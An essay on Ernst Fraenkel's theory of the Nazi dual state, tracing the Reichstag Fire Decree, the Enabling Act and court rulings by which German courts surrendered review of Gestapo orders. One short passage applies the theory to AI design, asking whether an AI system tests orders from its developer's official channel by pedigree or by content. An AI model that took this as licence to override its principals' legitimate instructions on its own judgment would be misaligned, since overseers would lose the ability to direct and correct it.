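# Fraenkel's dual state: regular legal channels alongside arbitrary power

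## Who Fraenkel was and what happened to German law in 1933

The dual state is Ernst Fraenkel's theory of how Nazi Germany was governed. Fraenkel was a Jewish lawyer who practised in Berlin until 1938 and secretly wrote the first version of his account there. In *The Dual State* (1941), he argued that the regime ruled in two ways at once. Courts and offices went on applying ordinary law, often with care, but political authorities could set the law aside in any case and do as they pleased. The theory starts from what happened to the German constitution in less than eight weeks of 1933.

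### January to March 1933

Germany was then a republic, called the Weimar Republic after the town where an assembly adopted its constitution in 1919. Voters elected a parliament, the Reichstag, and separately a president. A chancellor ran the government from day to day. On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg, a former general with little liking for democracy, appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. Hitler led the strongest party, and Fraenkel accepted that the appointment was constitutional.

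Article 48 also gave the president emergency powers. *The Weimar Republic*, a document for schools from Consider the Source NY, gives the text in English. If public order was "seriously disturbed or endangered", the president could take the measures necessary to restore it, with the army's help if needed. For that purpose he could "temporarily" suspend seven articles of the constitution that protected basic rights, but he had to inform the Reichstag without delay.

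German presidents had often used emergency powers before 1933. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, the republic's first president, Friedrich Ebert, used the constitution's emergency article 63 times in 1923–24 and gave the powers back after a short period each time. Hindenburg used it 60 times in 1932 alone. German courts had held, long before Hitler, that they could not review whether an emergency measure was necessary. Fraenkel contrasted this with a 1921 judgment from British-ruled Ireland, in which the judges claimed "the power and the duty" to decide for themselves whether a state of war existed. He doubted that a similar rule in Germany would have stopped the Nazis, but its absence let them pay lip service to the law in the first months, when they could not yet rely on the army and the civil service.

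On 27 February a 24-year-old Dutch militant, Marinus van der Lubbe, set fire to the Reichstag. The government falsely presented the fire as part of a Communist plot, and the next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree "for the Protection of People and State", usually known as the Reichstag Fire Decree. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree* has a full translation. The decree opens by citing Article 48 of the constitution and is described there as a defence "against communist acts of violence endangering the state". Article 48 listed seven constitutional articles that could be suspended "temporarily", and Article 1 of the decree suspended all of them "until further notice".

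The suspension covered personal liberty, free expression and the press, assembly and association, and the privacy of post, telegraph and telephone. The decree also lifted the legal limits on house searches, confiscations and restrictions of property. Article 2 allowed the national government to take over the powers of any German state that failed to restore order. Other articles punished disobedience to orders under the decree with prison or a fine, and introduced the death penalty for crimes including high treason and arson. Under the decree, which the Nazis never lifted, the police could arrest political opponents without a specific charge. They usually did this through protective custody, which meant detention by the political police without charge or trial, often in a concentration camp.

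Fraenkel's first chapter begins "Martial law provides the constitution of the Third Reich", and the next sentence calls this decree its "constitutional charter". He argued that martial law can belong to a constitutional order if there is a real threat to the rule of law, the government declares the emergency to restore the rule of law as early as possible, and the emergency ends once that is done. The Nazis had themselves brought about the breach of law that they claimed to be fighting. They used the emergency to abolish the constitution, and they kept it in force for years while describing Germany as an "island of peace". In his view, the coup d'état lay in their use of the decree to turn a temporary dictatorship into a permanent one, rather than in the fire or the decree's wording.

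Fraenkel put much of the blame on President Hindenburg's decision to have civil rather than military authorities enforce the state of emergency, a choice the constitution left to the president. This put Hitler's ministers in charge instead of the conservative generals, at a time when the party's Storm Troopers (the SA) were far weaker than the police and the army. Fraenkel called this the decisive act of Hindenburg's career, though he admitted that it was pointless to speculate about what the generals would have done.

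The Enabling Act followed on 24 March. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* describes how the regime got the required two-thirds majority in the Reichstag the day before. The regime kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from their seats and posted SA and SS men in the chamber. Only Social Democrats voted against the act. It let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution, provided that they left the Reichstag and the upper house in place as institutions. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but the regime renewed it.

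The Enabling Act was formally in order. Its preamble declares that it meets the requirements for a constitutional amendment. The country's highest court accepted the majority and overlooked the missing deputies, and most judges thought the process legitimate. Nazi writers therefore spoke of a "legal revolution", which Fraenkel dismissed as a legend. He accepted that the act mattered, because it gave Hitler's cabinet unlimited power to make rules. But he based his theory on the fire decree, which let the police act without any rules.

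### The Rechtsstaat and the courts

In those weeks Germany lost the Rechtsstaat, literally a "state of law", in which law binds the executive and courts control it. The idea is close to the English "rule of law". If the police in a Rechtsstaat close a shop or ban a newspaper, they need a legal ground, and the owner can ask a court to check whether they had one. The tradition was old; the limits on police power in Prussia, the largest German state, went back almost word for word to a legal code of 1794. Some younger jurists were glad to see the Rechtsstaat go. The constitutional lawyer Ernst Forsthoff wrote in 1933 that a state that was only a Rechtsstaat lacked honour and dignity.

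The courts, however, stayed open. The regime drove out Jewish and Social Democratic judges, but the remaining ones went on hearing cases, and German law reviews went on printing their decisions. These are the courts that matter most for Fraenkel's evidence:

| Court | Seat | What it heard |
|---|---|---|
| Reichsgericht (Reich Court) | Leipzig | Final appeals in civil and criminal cases from the whole country; also treason trials, until the new People's Court took these over in 1934 |
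| Prussian Supreme Administrative Court (Oberverwaltungsgericht) | Berlin | Challenges to orders of the police and other authorities in Prussia |
| Kammergericht | Berlin | Civil and criminal appeals from the Berlin region, and certain questions for all of Prussia |
| Reich Labour Court (Reichsarbeitsgericht) | Leipzig | Final appeals in disputes between employers and employees |
| Special courts (Sondergerichte) | Various cities | Political offences, from March 1933, by a shortened procedure and without appeal |

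The English edition of Fraenkel's book translates Kammergericht as "Prussian Supreme Court", which is easily confused with the Supreme Administrative Court. The two were separate courts and did not always treat the new regime's claims the same way.

### Ernst Fraenkel and his book

Fraenkel (1898–1975) came from a Jewish merchant family in Cologne. Both his parents died when he was young. He volunteered for the army in 1916 and fought on the Western Front. After the war he studied law in Frankfurt under Hugo Sinzheimer, who held Germany's first chair in labour law. He became a Social Democrat and advised the metalworkers' union. From 1927 he practised law in Berlin, where he later shared an office in the union's headquarters with Franz Neumann, who later wrote a rival account of the Nazi state.

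Fraenkel's background in labour law may have shaped his theory. German legal thought tended to treat law and the state as nearly the same thing, but labour law did not fit this view, because unions and employers' associations made binding agreements without any statute. The historian Wildt (2011), in *Die Transformation des Ausnahmezustands*, suggests that this background taught Fraenkel to study politics apart from the formal order of the state. Fraenkel's own explanation was more personal. He was formally an equal member of the bar, but the ruling party harassed and humiliated him wherever he went. He later wrote that this double position made him alert to the regime's contradictions. He got the idea of the dual state from a labour case in which he acted, which went to the Reich Labour Court twice.

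Fraenkel could keep practising law because of his war service. On 2 May 1933 the SA stormed the union buildings, and a week later Fraenkel received notice that, as a Jew, he could no longer represent clients. But the new law on admission to the bar exempted front-line veterans, at Hindenburg's urging. Fraenkel submitted proof of his service and had his licence back within days, while Neumann, who had no such exemption, fled. Jens Meierhenrich, who introduces the 2017 edition of Fraenkel's book, cites estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of Germany's roughly 4,400 Jewish lawyers escaped this first purge.

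Fraenkel stayed in Germany, defended the regime's opponents, and wrote under false names for the paper of a socialist resistance group, the Internationaler Sozialistischer Kampfbund. One of these articles, published in 1937, was the first printed version of the theory. He developed it into a book manuscript, written in German between 1936 and 1938. He worked in Berlin's libraries, which he could use because he was a member of the bar, and ordered books on unrelated subjects to mislead informers.

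The danger also limited the evidence Fraenkel could use. He could not have hidden a survey or a set of interviews from the Gestapo, the secret state police. His own cases were too few to support a general argument, and writing them up might have exposed his clients. He therefore relied on published court decisions. He conceded that censorship had spoiled the record of the People's Court and the other political criminal courts. He thought the record of the remaining courts was usable, because law journals regularly printed judgments that party loyalists then attacked in long notes. This defence seems fair, but his choice of evidence means that readers of the book learn about the Gestapo mostly from what ordinary judges wrote about it.

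A client, the coal merchant Wilhelm Urban, hid the draft for a time before an official of the French embassy took it to Paris in his diplomatic luggage. Fraenkel and his wife left Germany on 20 September 1938. According to Wildt, friends had warned Fraenkel that he would soon be arrested. Ten weeks after the couple left, the regime banned the last Jewish lawyers from practice.

The couple went to London and then to the United States, where Fraenkel enrolled as a law student in Chicago and reworked the manuscript for American readers. The sociologist Edward Shils translated it with Edith Lowenstein and Klaus Knorr, and Oxford University Press published it in New York around the turn of 1941. Fraenkel maintained that he had changed mostly details, but Meierhenrich finds the 1941 book cooler in tone and much less Marxist than the Berlin draft. Both versions describe only prewar Germany.

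After the war Fraenkel advised the American authorities in South Korea, and in 1953 he became a professor at the Free University of Berlin. A German edition of *The Dual State* appeared only in 1974, the year before his death. He had never expected one and had not kept the final German manuscript, so Manuela Schöps had to translate the English text back into German. This was difficult because the English version had replaced many German legal concepts with American ones. Fraenkel largely rewrote the section on court review of police orders and dropped the one on the separation of powers.

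### The two states, and a question about AI

The normative state is the part of the dual state that applies statutes, court decisions and administrative rules in the ordinary way. Under it, a German in 1936 could still sue on a contract, defend his property or dispute his taxes, and expect the judge to follow the written law.

The prerogative state is the part of the dual state that acts by discretion and force, without legal limits. Its German name, Massnahmenstaat, means "state of measures". A measure (Massnahme) is a decision that an authority makes for one situation and a political purpose, without applying a general rule.

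The English word "prerogative" can mislead because the philosopher John Locke had used it for a ruler's power to do public good without a rule. Fraenkel denied any connection with Locke's theory. The normative state was not a surviving Rechtsstaat, because although its courts applied law, the prerogative state had the power to decide which cases the law would govern. Fraenkel described this power as jurisdiction over all other jurisdictions.

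Fraenkel wrote about judges and officials, but his account bears on a problem in the design of AI systems, which is how much a system can infer about an order from the fact that it came through the right channel. Developers instruct some of these systems to trust orders that arrive through a proper channel, such as the official process by which a company trains and directs its models. A system can judge an order from its principals, the people and bodies whose instructions it is supposed to follow, by who issued it and through what procedure (a pedigree test) or by what it commands (a content test). Trust in a proper channel rests on pedigree. In Fraenkel's Germany the proper channels worked, in that the president signed the decree, the official gazette printed the laws and the courts applied them, but the regime still exercised arbitrary power.

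## How the two systems fit together in one state

Fraenkel stated that the normative state has the presumption of jurisdiction and the prerogative state has jurisdiction over jurisdiction (2017 edition, p. 57). Jurisdiction here means the authority to deal with a case. The presumption means that, by default, the usual office or court handles a lease, a tax bill or a theft under the written law. The political authorities can take any case away from that office or court, even after it has ruled, and no law specifies when they may do so.

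Registrars, for instance, issued hundreds of birth certificates every day, as the law required. The same law applied to a Jewish lawyer who had emigrated, but when he asked for his certificate, the registrar consulted the state police, who forbade issuing it. The Reichsgericht let the refusal stand.

Werner Best, the Gestapo's legal counsel, said that if the administrative courts kept granting pedlars' licences to Jews, former members of the French Foreign Legion or other "undesirables", the Gestapo would confiscate the licences. If anyone lost prestige over this, he said, it would not be the Gestapo, which "always has the last word in such matters".

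The idea draws partly on Carl Schmitt, a constitutional lawyer who joined the Nazis in 1933. Schmitt had defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of emergency. Wildt points out that Schmitt thought in absolutes, while Fraenkel described a process. In the Germany Fraenkel described, the emergency never ended, and officials invoked it case by case while ordinary law otherwise stayed in force.

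### What made a case political

The courts tried at first to confine the prerogative state to politics, so they had to define politics. The Kammergericht defined it by subject matter, as whatever involved the domestic and foreign security of the state. Under such a definition, a lawyer can argue that his client's case has nothing to do with security.

Fraenkel compared this definition with a survey of the year 1936 by an official of the Ministry of Justice. The official reported that since August of that year Hitler had, for political reasons, barred the courts from hearing church cases involving currency offences, "moral transgressions" or malicious attacks on the state. Attacks on the state are political on almost any view, but Fraenkel saw no link between state security and the homosexual acts of two obscure monks. Hitler's order allowed the regime, which was in conflict with the Catholic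 Church, to jail the accused indefinitely without trial. Fraenkel concluded that "politics is that which political authorities choose to define as political" (p. 42).

The definition is deliberately circular, because a lawyer cannot argue against a claim that rests only on who makes it. Judges went on to treat taxi associations and driving licences as political matters. Reuss, a Nazi authority on administrative law, distinguished between actually and potentially political matters, and he counted all of private life among the latter. How much was actually political changed from one moment to the next. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, wanted to go further. He thought it self-evident that administrative courts should not review questions of political discretion, and he also wanted to bar them from any other matter of special importance to the state.

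### State and party

Fraenkel used the word "state" for the entire public machine, including the Nazi party. His introduction rules out the common reading of the dual state as the old civil service on one side and the party on the other. Hitler had drawn such a line in a speech in July 1936, when he assigned government and legislation to the party and administration to the state. Fraenkel thought this had little value as a legal explanation, because party and state bodies were active in both fields. The amount Nazi jurists wrote about state and party encouraged him in this view, since he thought they habitually made noise about minor issues to obscure the major ones.

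The Gestapo, the main agency of the prerogative state, was a state body set up by Prussian statutes. The SA belonged to the party, but when a dismissed employee sued it for his pay, the Reich Labour Court rejected the SA's claim to stand above the courts. Fraenkel considered this ruling basic to his theory, because a general immunity for the party would have denied the normative state. Yet when a party district leader judged an employee politically unreliable, his opinion was decisive in practice. The party was therefore subject to the law as an employer, but not when it judged people's politics. Courts could also belong to either system, and Fraenkel counted the People's Court and the special courts among the creations of the prerogative state.

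This misreading has lasted, and Meierhenrich finds it in the work of Karl Dietrich Bracher, one of Germany's most respected historians, and in the American historian Robert Paxton's *The Anatomy of Fascism*. Wildt reads Fraenkel as criticizing the flattering picture of an innocent bureaucracy that stood apart from the movement that destroyed law and state. If the division had been between state and party, a registrar could have defended himself by pointing to his post. On Fraenkel's account, that defense fails because the same registrar could issue one certificate under the statute and refuse the next on the word of the Gestapo.

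### Why the normative state was not a Rechtsstaat

In Fraenkel's account, Nazi Germany had inverted the Rechtsstaat, because the police now controlled the courts for political expediency. One might object that every modern state gives its officials some discretion, and that the Gestapo merely had a great deal of it. Many ordinary agencies in Nazi Germany also worked under statutes so vague that they amounted to general permission to intervene.

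Fraenkel's example was the Foreign Exchange Control Office, whose officials had very wide discretion, but only over foreign exchange. If they acted outside that field, an ordinary court could declare the act void. The Gestapo's power was not limited to any field, so Fraenkel considered it different in kind from the currency office's discretion, however wide. This distinction is clear in law but less secure in practice, because it relies on a court to enforce the limit, and the political authorities could take that case away from the court too.

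Fraenkel found an objection from older German legal theory harder to answer. Before 1914, lawyers recognised a fourth function of the state besides legislation, administration and the courts. They called it "government" (Regierung), and it covered acts of high policy that did not simply carry out a law. Schmitt wrote in 1927 that even a Rechtsstaat always contains some political elements of this kind. If the prerogative state were only this fourth power under a new name, little would have changed in 1933. Fraenkel replied that the older power covered only one part of the state's activity and had legal limits. The political sphere of the Nazi state had no such limits and could take in all of public and private life, so it could not be one power among several.

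Fraenkel thought the doctrine behind the dual state had come from international law. In 1929 Carl Bilfinger, a professor at Halle, argued that general norms must give way on issues vital to the state's existence. A state could therefore repudiate any rule of international law if its security was at stake, and Bilfinger saw the same reservation in the emergency clauses of constitutions. Schmitt later called this reservation more fundamental than any treaty. According to Fraenkel, the German right built its theory of domestic politics on this idea of a sovereign that no rule could ultimately bind. On this theory, the state could treat its citizens as it had claimed the right to treat foreign powers.

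Legality therefore lasted only as long as the regime tolerated it. On page 71 Fraenkel says that the normative state had no legal guarantee of its stability and depended on Nazi attitudes permeating the whole state. He meant that only the regime's own preferences protected it, and that one of those preferences was to leave business largely alone. Reuss worried about officials abusing their power and appealed to the old principles of administrative law. Fraenkel answered that a power without legal limits cannot be abused in the legal sense. All anyone could do was tell the official that he had violated the principles of National Socialism by disturbing economic life.

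### Why the regime left most matters to the law

The prerogative state's jurisdiction was legally unlimited, but in practice the political authorities set limits on it, which they could change. Fraenkel called this the most significant feature of the German constitution of his day. In 1938, for example, the Saxon administrative court accepted that an authority could use the Reichstag Fire Decree to refuse a building permit without giving reasons, but it insisted that this was an exception which left the other laws and procedures in force.

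Fraenkel turned again to Best, who had published an article on police law in 1937, to explain why the regime kept some of its activities under rules. Best wanted the political police to be free of legal restraint, but he also wrote that many state activities should follow rules so that people could predict them and plan accordingly. He argued that the state should bind itself in this way where the "constructive forces of the nation" needed it. Fraenkel thought this was the clearest analysis of the regime's structure by any Nazi jurist.

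Best's article is weaker confirmation of the dual state theory than it looks, because Best had not arrived at the idea independently. In his 1974 preface, Fraenkel revealed that his friend Martin Gauger, a lawyer for the Lutheran Church, had explained the theory to Best during a visit about confiscated church funds. The article then largely repeated what Gauger had said. Fraenkel and Gauger saw it as a "macabre confirmation". It does show that a senior Gestapo lawyer recognised his own state in the description and was willing to sign his name to it.

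Best did not say who the constructive forces were. Nazi theory would have defined them by race, and the regime did deny Jews the protection of the normative state. But race could not be the only criterion, since a party or state agency could withdraw that protection from any "Aryan" too. Fraenkel observed that the leaders of private business generally counted as constructive. Schmitt had prepared the ground for this in November 1932, when he told an association of Ruhr industrialists that a strong state would tolerate no hostile movements but would leave room for free individual enterprise. In his first Reichstag speech as chancellor, in March 1933, Hitler promised to encourage private initiative and recognise private property. Because the regime left room for private business, Fraenkel avoided the word "totalitarian", which suggested to many readers a state that controls everything.

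Fraenkel's economic explanation starts from the sociologist Max Weber's view that capitalism cannot work without a rational legal system. A firm that borrows, builds and hires has to be able to estimate what the courts and the tax office will do in the coming years, and nobody can estimate what an arbitrary police force will do. Yet Nazi Germany had both an arbitrary police force and a capitalist economy. Fraenkel argued that this was possible because the regime mostly kept arbitrary power out of business. He also argued that, whether or not the economy is capitalist, a government can control 80 million people according to a plan only if definite rules govern their dealings with the state and with one another. In any large society with advanced technology, people far below the top have to make many decisions, and they need a stable framework for making them. In Germany, private property,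 contracts and private firms happened to provide that framework.

Nazi controls on firms were extensive, and the ordinary law of the normative state governed much of this control as well as the market. The prerogative state had a more indirect economic role, which Fraenkel explained through rearmament. On an index that sets 1928 at 100, consumer goods output rose from 74 in 1932 to 118.1 in 1938, while investment goods output rose from 35.4 in 1932 to 140.5 in early 1939. To hold consumption down and free resources for arms, the government kept wage rates near their Depression level. Fraenkel did not believe that Hitler could have done this if trade unions had still been functioning. By arresting labour leaders, the police thus served the same policy as the judges who enforced contracts.

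Businessmen felt the prerogative state too, though mostly as a threat. Nobody could predict when the political authorities would intervene, so a careful owner kept well within the stricter regulations. Fraenkel noted that the threat worked best when used sparingly, since too many interventions would upset the whole economy.

In 1937 Fraenkel described the dual state in Marxist terms, as the superstructure of a capitalism that could no longer live without politics. He was more careful in his 1941 book, where he rejected the view that the Nazis merely served big business and pointed out that industrialists now had to share power with the party and could not remove its leaders. He wrote that the Nazis had acted "as if" protecting monopolies and threatened industries were their main economic aim, and left later researchers to find out how much truth lay in the words "as if". His caution is justified,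 because his argument shows that the regime gained from predictable law but not that it kept the courts open for that reason. Neumann denied that an economy of monopolies needed general laws at all.

### Legality as disguise

Routine legality also hid the regime's arbitrary power. Fraenkel's best evidence for this comes from Franzen, a former Nazi minister who wrote a book on statutes and judges. Franzen held that the prevailing standard in the Third Reich was political, meaning that a movement fights its enemies to maintain itself, whether or not they are bad people. He thought most of the population would not appreciate this, so the regime had to discredit its enemies morally and let its followers believe they were taking part in a moral and legal crusade. Fraenkel concluded that the political authorities used the normative state to give their own aims the appearance of law. The ordinary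 courts were useful for this because so much of their work really was ordinary law.

The regime protected its appearance of legality. In 1938 the Reichsgericht upheld the conviction of a pastor who had prayed aloud for a social worker and mentioned that she was still in protective custody although a court had decided in her favour. The judges objected that his listeners might have concluded that the state was acting arbitrarily. Fraenkel remarked that only a few high officials could speak of the state's dual nature, and Best was one of them. Best did so in a yearbook for jurists, so the regime seems to have been more concerned with hiding it from congregations than from lawyers.

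### Competing and complementary

Fraenkel describes the two states as "competitive and not complementary" on page 46, but on page 71 he calls the normative state "a necessary complement" to the prerogative state. Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, and he does not comment on this. They can both be true if they are answers to different questions.

On page 46, Fraenkel begins to discuss how officials decided cases. At that level the two states competed, because they applied opposing standards to the same dispute. A court asked what the rule required, the political police asked what served the regime, and only one answer could stand. Fraenkel compares this relation to that between secular and church law. On page 71 he discusses the regime as a whole, which needed predictable contracts as well as terror and could not get both from the same institutions. He had already written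 in a 1937 article that the two structures stood side by side and worked against each other. Meierhenrich similarly reads the book as an account of two complementary halves in tension.

The Gestapo could take a case from the courts whenever it wanted, and Fraenkel judged that the courts' resistance had weakened by the beginning of 1936.

The prerogative state also changed the offices it left alone. Fraenkel noticed that agencies with limited powers tended to imitate those without limits and widen their own discretion. The regime had silenced public opinion, which might once have resisted this. People's sense of justice had also dulled, so they accepted any office with limits as a legal institution, however freely it acted within them. Meierhenrich calls this process institutional mimicking.

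It is hard to tell how much of the change was imitation. Fraenkel gives another cause: the state had been taking on more economic tasks and needed more discretion to perform them. The import controls that the Nazis greatly expanded began under Heinrich Brüning's government in 1931. A currency office with vague powers might have looked similar under any government short of foreign exchange.

The evidence from the courts is better. Building on the legal scholar Horst Dreier, Meierhenrich distinguishes three ways the prerogative state affected the normative state. The political authorities could override an office or a court. The courts' power of review could shrink, either because a statute reduced it or because judges gave it up unasked. Judges could also decide cases on political rather than legal grounds, as a Munich court did in 1937 when it sentenced a man a second time for the same act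 of treason. According to Meierhenrich, nobody forced the judges to do this.

Fraenkel had a test for how far arbitrary power could override the law before the normative state ceased to exist. Under what he called an external reservation, the political police could remove a case from regular legal channels. Under an internal reservation, judges and officials would themselves set a statute aside whenever Nazi principles seemed to require it. The normative state could survive the external kind because the law still governed every case the police left alone. The internal kind would have destroyed it because the law would not reliably govern any case.

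Hermann Göring defended the authority of statutes in November 1934, when he told judges and prosecutors that the law was the promulgated will of the Leader and that a judge who departed from it was disloyal. Fraenkel suspected that Göring would have spoken differently to his appointees in the Gestapo, and noted that lectures to them did not appear in print. Fraenkel thought that attempts to introduce an internal reservation had so far failed, except where Jews were concerned.

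Commentators disagree about whether Fraenkel expected the dual state to last. A recent blog post, *The dual state (1938)*, presents the duality as a continuing necessity for a country preparing a war economy. Meierhenrich writes that Fraenkel considered it "merely a transitory phenomenon". The phrase comes from Fraenkel's introduction, where it describes an opinion he rejects. He pointed out to those who expected the prerogative state to fade that it was gaining ground in the court records, and he used the argument about 80 million people against those who saw the normative state as a dying remnant. Yet the last page of the book calls the dual state the product of "a transitional period wrought with tension". Fraenkel probably expected neither half to vanish soon and thought the balance between them would keep moving. Wildt notes that he saw it move only away from the normative state.

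## Court decisions that removed political cases from the law

Fraenkel based his account of the courts' weakening resistance mainly on judgments published between 1933 and 1939. He gives the court, date and page for nearly all of them, so readers can trace the change ruling by ruling and check his claims.

The worst cases, the political criminal trials, are mostly missing from this record. A few treason judgments appeared in print, one apparently by accident, but Fraenkel usually had to infer how judges treated the regime's opponents from civil and administrative disputes. He pointed out that these disputes concerned people's livelihoods, not their lives or liberty.

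Fraenkel also chose the cases himself. He did not count how many people challenged the police or how many won, so the book cannot show how often courts deferred to the police. A published judgment shows only that judges were willing to put their names to an argument. That is good evidence for most of what Fraenkel claimed, since he was writing about legal doctrine. He also reported rulings that went against the regime.

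### Stretching the Reichstag Fire Decree

A court that wanted to limit the decree of 28 February 1933 could rely on the words "until further notice" or on the preamble's reference to Communist violence.

On 22 October 1934, in a case about expropriation, the Reichsgericht accepted that the decree had suspended the constitution's guarantee of property, but stressed that the suspension would last only until further notice. Five days earlier the Reich Labour Court had rejected a claim from an employee of the Soviet trade delegation in Germany, whom a police-appointed commissar had dismissed. The judges doubted that the police could normally give a commissar such powers, and they were not sure that the decree allowed it either, so they relied on the state's right to defend itself. But they wrote about the emergency in the past tense, as belonging to the first half of 1933. Fraenkel took this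 as a hint that normal law should now resume.

Article 137 of the constitution, on religious freedom, set another limit, because the president could not suspend it. In March 1934 the special court in Darmstadt acquitted a group of Jehovah's Witnesses for this reason, although the authorities had used the decree to ban their association. Ernst Huber, the professor of constitutional law at Kiel, objected in a law journal that the new legislation had used the Weimar constitution's procedures for the sake of public order but did not get its legitimacy from that constitution.

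Few courts followed Darmstadt. In March 1935 a court in Dresden interpreted the interior minister's ban on the Witnesses as an amendment to the constitution, which meant that a minister could repeal a basic right by administrative order. The Reichsgericht was more careful. In September 1935 it agreed that Article 137 was still in force but held that it did not protect a religious association whose activities were incompatible with public order. By February 1938 it had gone much further. A lower court had dismissed charges against a Solingen family for worshipping at home, reasoning that the ban on the sect did not cover family prayers. The Reichsgericht reversed this and ruled that such services were punishable even within the family.

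The decree's reference to Communists should have been harder to get around, because most of the people the police were now pursuing were plainly not Communists. The Kammergericht got around it with a theory of indirect Communist danger. Its best-known case concerned members of a Catholic youth organisation who had gone on hikes and held athletic contests, contrary to a local ordinance based on the decree. The young Catholics opposed Communism, but the judges reasoned that the National Socialists wanted a united people, that displays of religious difference outside church divided the people, and that this division helped the Communists.

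Fraenkel's account of this case contains mistakes. He dates the ruling 8 December 1935 in his text but 12 July in his note. He also writes that the Kammergericht acquitted the hikers, which contradicts the reasoning he then quotes. Presumably the lower court had acquitted them.

The Kammergericht had already used the theory in March 1935, when it convicted a minister of the Confessing Church, the Protestant movement that resisted Nazi control of the churches. He had sent the parents of his Sunday school pupils a letter criticising the pro-Nazi "German Christians". The court held that an indirect danger was enough, because discontent with the new order prepared the ground for Communists. In August 1936 the Reichsgericht accepted the same theory as the basis for a ban on opponents of vaccination.

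Other courts stopped requiring that Communists be involved. A Berlin court wrote in November 1933 that every attack on public safety was Communist "in a broader sense". In September 1936 the Württemberg Administrative Court stated that the decree covered any danger to public order, whatever its source. In that case, a private child welfare association wanted to transfer its assets to the Innere Mission, a Protestant charity, but the authorities wanted them to go to the Nazi welfare organisation. The association argued that taking its property had nothing to do with defending the state. The court answered that protecting public order included preserving the wealth of the national community.

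In January 1938 the administrative court of Baden upheld a ban on a Protestant women's association that cared for the sick in a small town. The association competed with the local Red Cross, which National Socialists ran, and the interior minister had declared that the competition harmed important concerns of the state. The court considered itself bound by the minister's view and did not try to connect the nurses with Communism.

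To reach these results, judges had to treat the decree's preamble as a statement of motive with no legal force. Fraenkel noticed that Nazi jurists did not apply this rule everywhere. Ernst Swoboda, a professor at the German University in Prague, complained that lawyers in Czechoslovakia had been insincere and dishonest in dismissing the preambles to their statutes as rhetoric.

### How the Prussian administrative court gave up review

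Once the decree covered almost anything, the remaining protection was a court that could check how the police used it. In Prussia this was the Supreme Administrative Court, which at first restrained the police. On 25 October 1934 it ruled that people could appeal even against orders in the field of the "political police". On 10 January 1935 it held that the decree had not extended police powers beyond their ordinary scope, and that an order exceeding that scope was void unless another law expressly allowed it.

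This protection was weaker than it appears. In a judgment dated 24 October 1934, the same court had called for the widest possible discretion in political cases, so there might be little left to review on appeal. The Prussian government had also told the police on 3 March 1933 that they could exceed the usual limits. According to Fraenkel, the Gestapo disregarded the court's rulings. The Kammergericht sided with the government in May 1935, holding that nobody could appeal on the ground that a measure was unnecessary or inappropriate.

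Some courts had never resisted. In January 1934 a court in Tübingen refused legal aid to a man who wanted to sue the state for wrongly holding him in a concentration camp. On 7 October 1934 the Prussian court's counterpart in Hamburg refused to hear the appeal of a civic association with Jewish and non-Jewish members, because the political police had dissolved the association. Less than three weeks later, the Prussian court claimed the right of review. Fraenkel put the Tübingen and Hamburg rulings in a note. Given these rulings, his story of gradual retreat seems to fit the Prussian court better than German courts in general.

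On 2 May 1935 the Prussian court ruled for the first time that it could not review Gestapo orders. In Prussia people could challenge only the kinds of police order that a statute listed, whereas in several other German states they could challenge any order of an administrative authority. A law of November 1933 had made the Gestapo a special police force, and the court reasoned that no statute listed the new force's orders. The court kept its power to review orders of the ordinary police, even when they acted on behalf of the Gestapo. Three weeks later it added that an order's political character was not enough to exclude review.

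The court could still annul ordinary police orders under these rules. In December 1935 it annulled two measures against several Roma, whom the judges called gypsies. The police had taken them into custody and ordered them out of a municipality because the residents objected to their presence. The court held that the residents' hostility did not make the Roma a danger to public order, and that the police could expel Germans from their place of residence only for reasons listed in the law on freedom of movement.

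Fraenkel compared this with the case of Koeppen, a director of the national bank, who had evicted a tenant for not paying rent. A Berlin newspaper run by the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, took up the story, and a Nazi party official led a demonstration against Koeppen. The police took him into protective custody because of the demonstration. The authorities called his arrest politically necessary, and the courts did not help him. The Roma had legal protection because the police had not yet made their case political.

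On 10 February 1936 a Prussian law defined the Gestapo's general powers. Section 7 barred the administrative courts from reviewing the Gestapo's "orders and affairs". On 1 March the *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi party's newspaper, attacked the Supreme Administrative Court as reactionary. On 19 March the court ruled on the appeal of a missionary whom a district magistrate had expelled from the district because of the church conflict.

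By the reasoning of the December ruling, the expulsion was illegal. The magistrate was also not a member of the Gestapo, so the court could have reviewed his order under the ruling of May 1935. Instead, it dismissed the appeal. Fraenkel wrote that the last vestige of the rule of law in Germany had been "abolished by exploiting a printer's error". By his account, the law was supposed to exempt "orders and affairs" of the Gestapo from review, but the printer had set "in" for "and", which produced "orders in affairs" of the Gestapo. That wording exempted any order whose subject belonged to the Gestapo's field, whoever had issued it. The court found that the magistrate's order was obviously meant to serve the security of the state, and therefore refused to examine it.

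Archival records confirm the ruling and its importance. EHRI's *Nicht angeführt (Unanfechtbarkeit polizeilicher Verfügungen staatspolizeilichen Inhalts)*, an entry in a catalogue of Holocaust archives, describes a circular of 30 September 1936 that sent the decision of 19 March to the Gestapo's head office and the regional state police offices. The entry gives the same journal reference as Fraenkel and summarises the decision as removing orders "of state police content" from review by the administrative courts. This matches his account, since the test was the subject of an order, not the office that issued it. Hempfer (1974), in *Die nationalsozialistische Staatsauffassung in der Rechtsprechung des Preußischen Oberverwaltungsgerichts*, later covered the exclusion of the administrative courts from Gestapo matters as a separate topic within a broader study of the Prussian court.

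The evidence for the misprint is still only Fraenkel's own account, which cites the Prussian statute book of 1936. Even if the printer did make the mistake, it may have mattered less than Fraenkel thought. The phrase "affairs of the Gestapo" is broad with either word in front of it, and a court that the party press had attacked eighteen days earlier could probably have reached the same result without the misprint. This was also not quite the last vestige of review, since Fraenkel reports that in January 1938 the courts of Baden still claimed the power to review political acts of the police.

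On 10 November 1938 the Supreme Administrative Court set out what it would no longer review:

1. anything the Gestapo did itself;
2. acts of the ordinary police on a specific order from the Gestapo;
3. acts of the ordinary police under a general order from the Gestapo;
4. acts of the ordinary police, without any such order, in a matter that belonged to the Gestapo's field.

The court would still intervene if the ordinary police had gone beyond the Gestapo's orders or had taken over a power reserved for the Gestapo. A citizen could not, however, complain that the police had broken the law.

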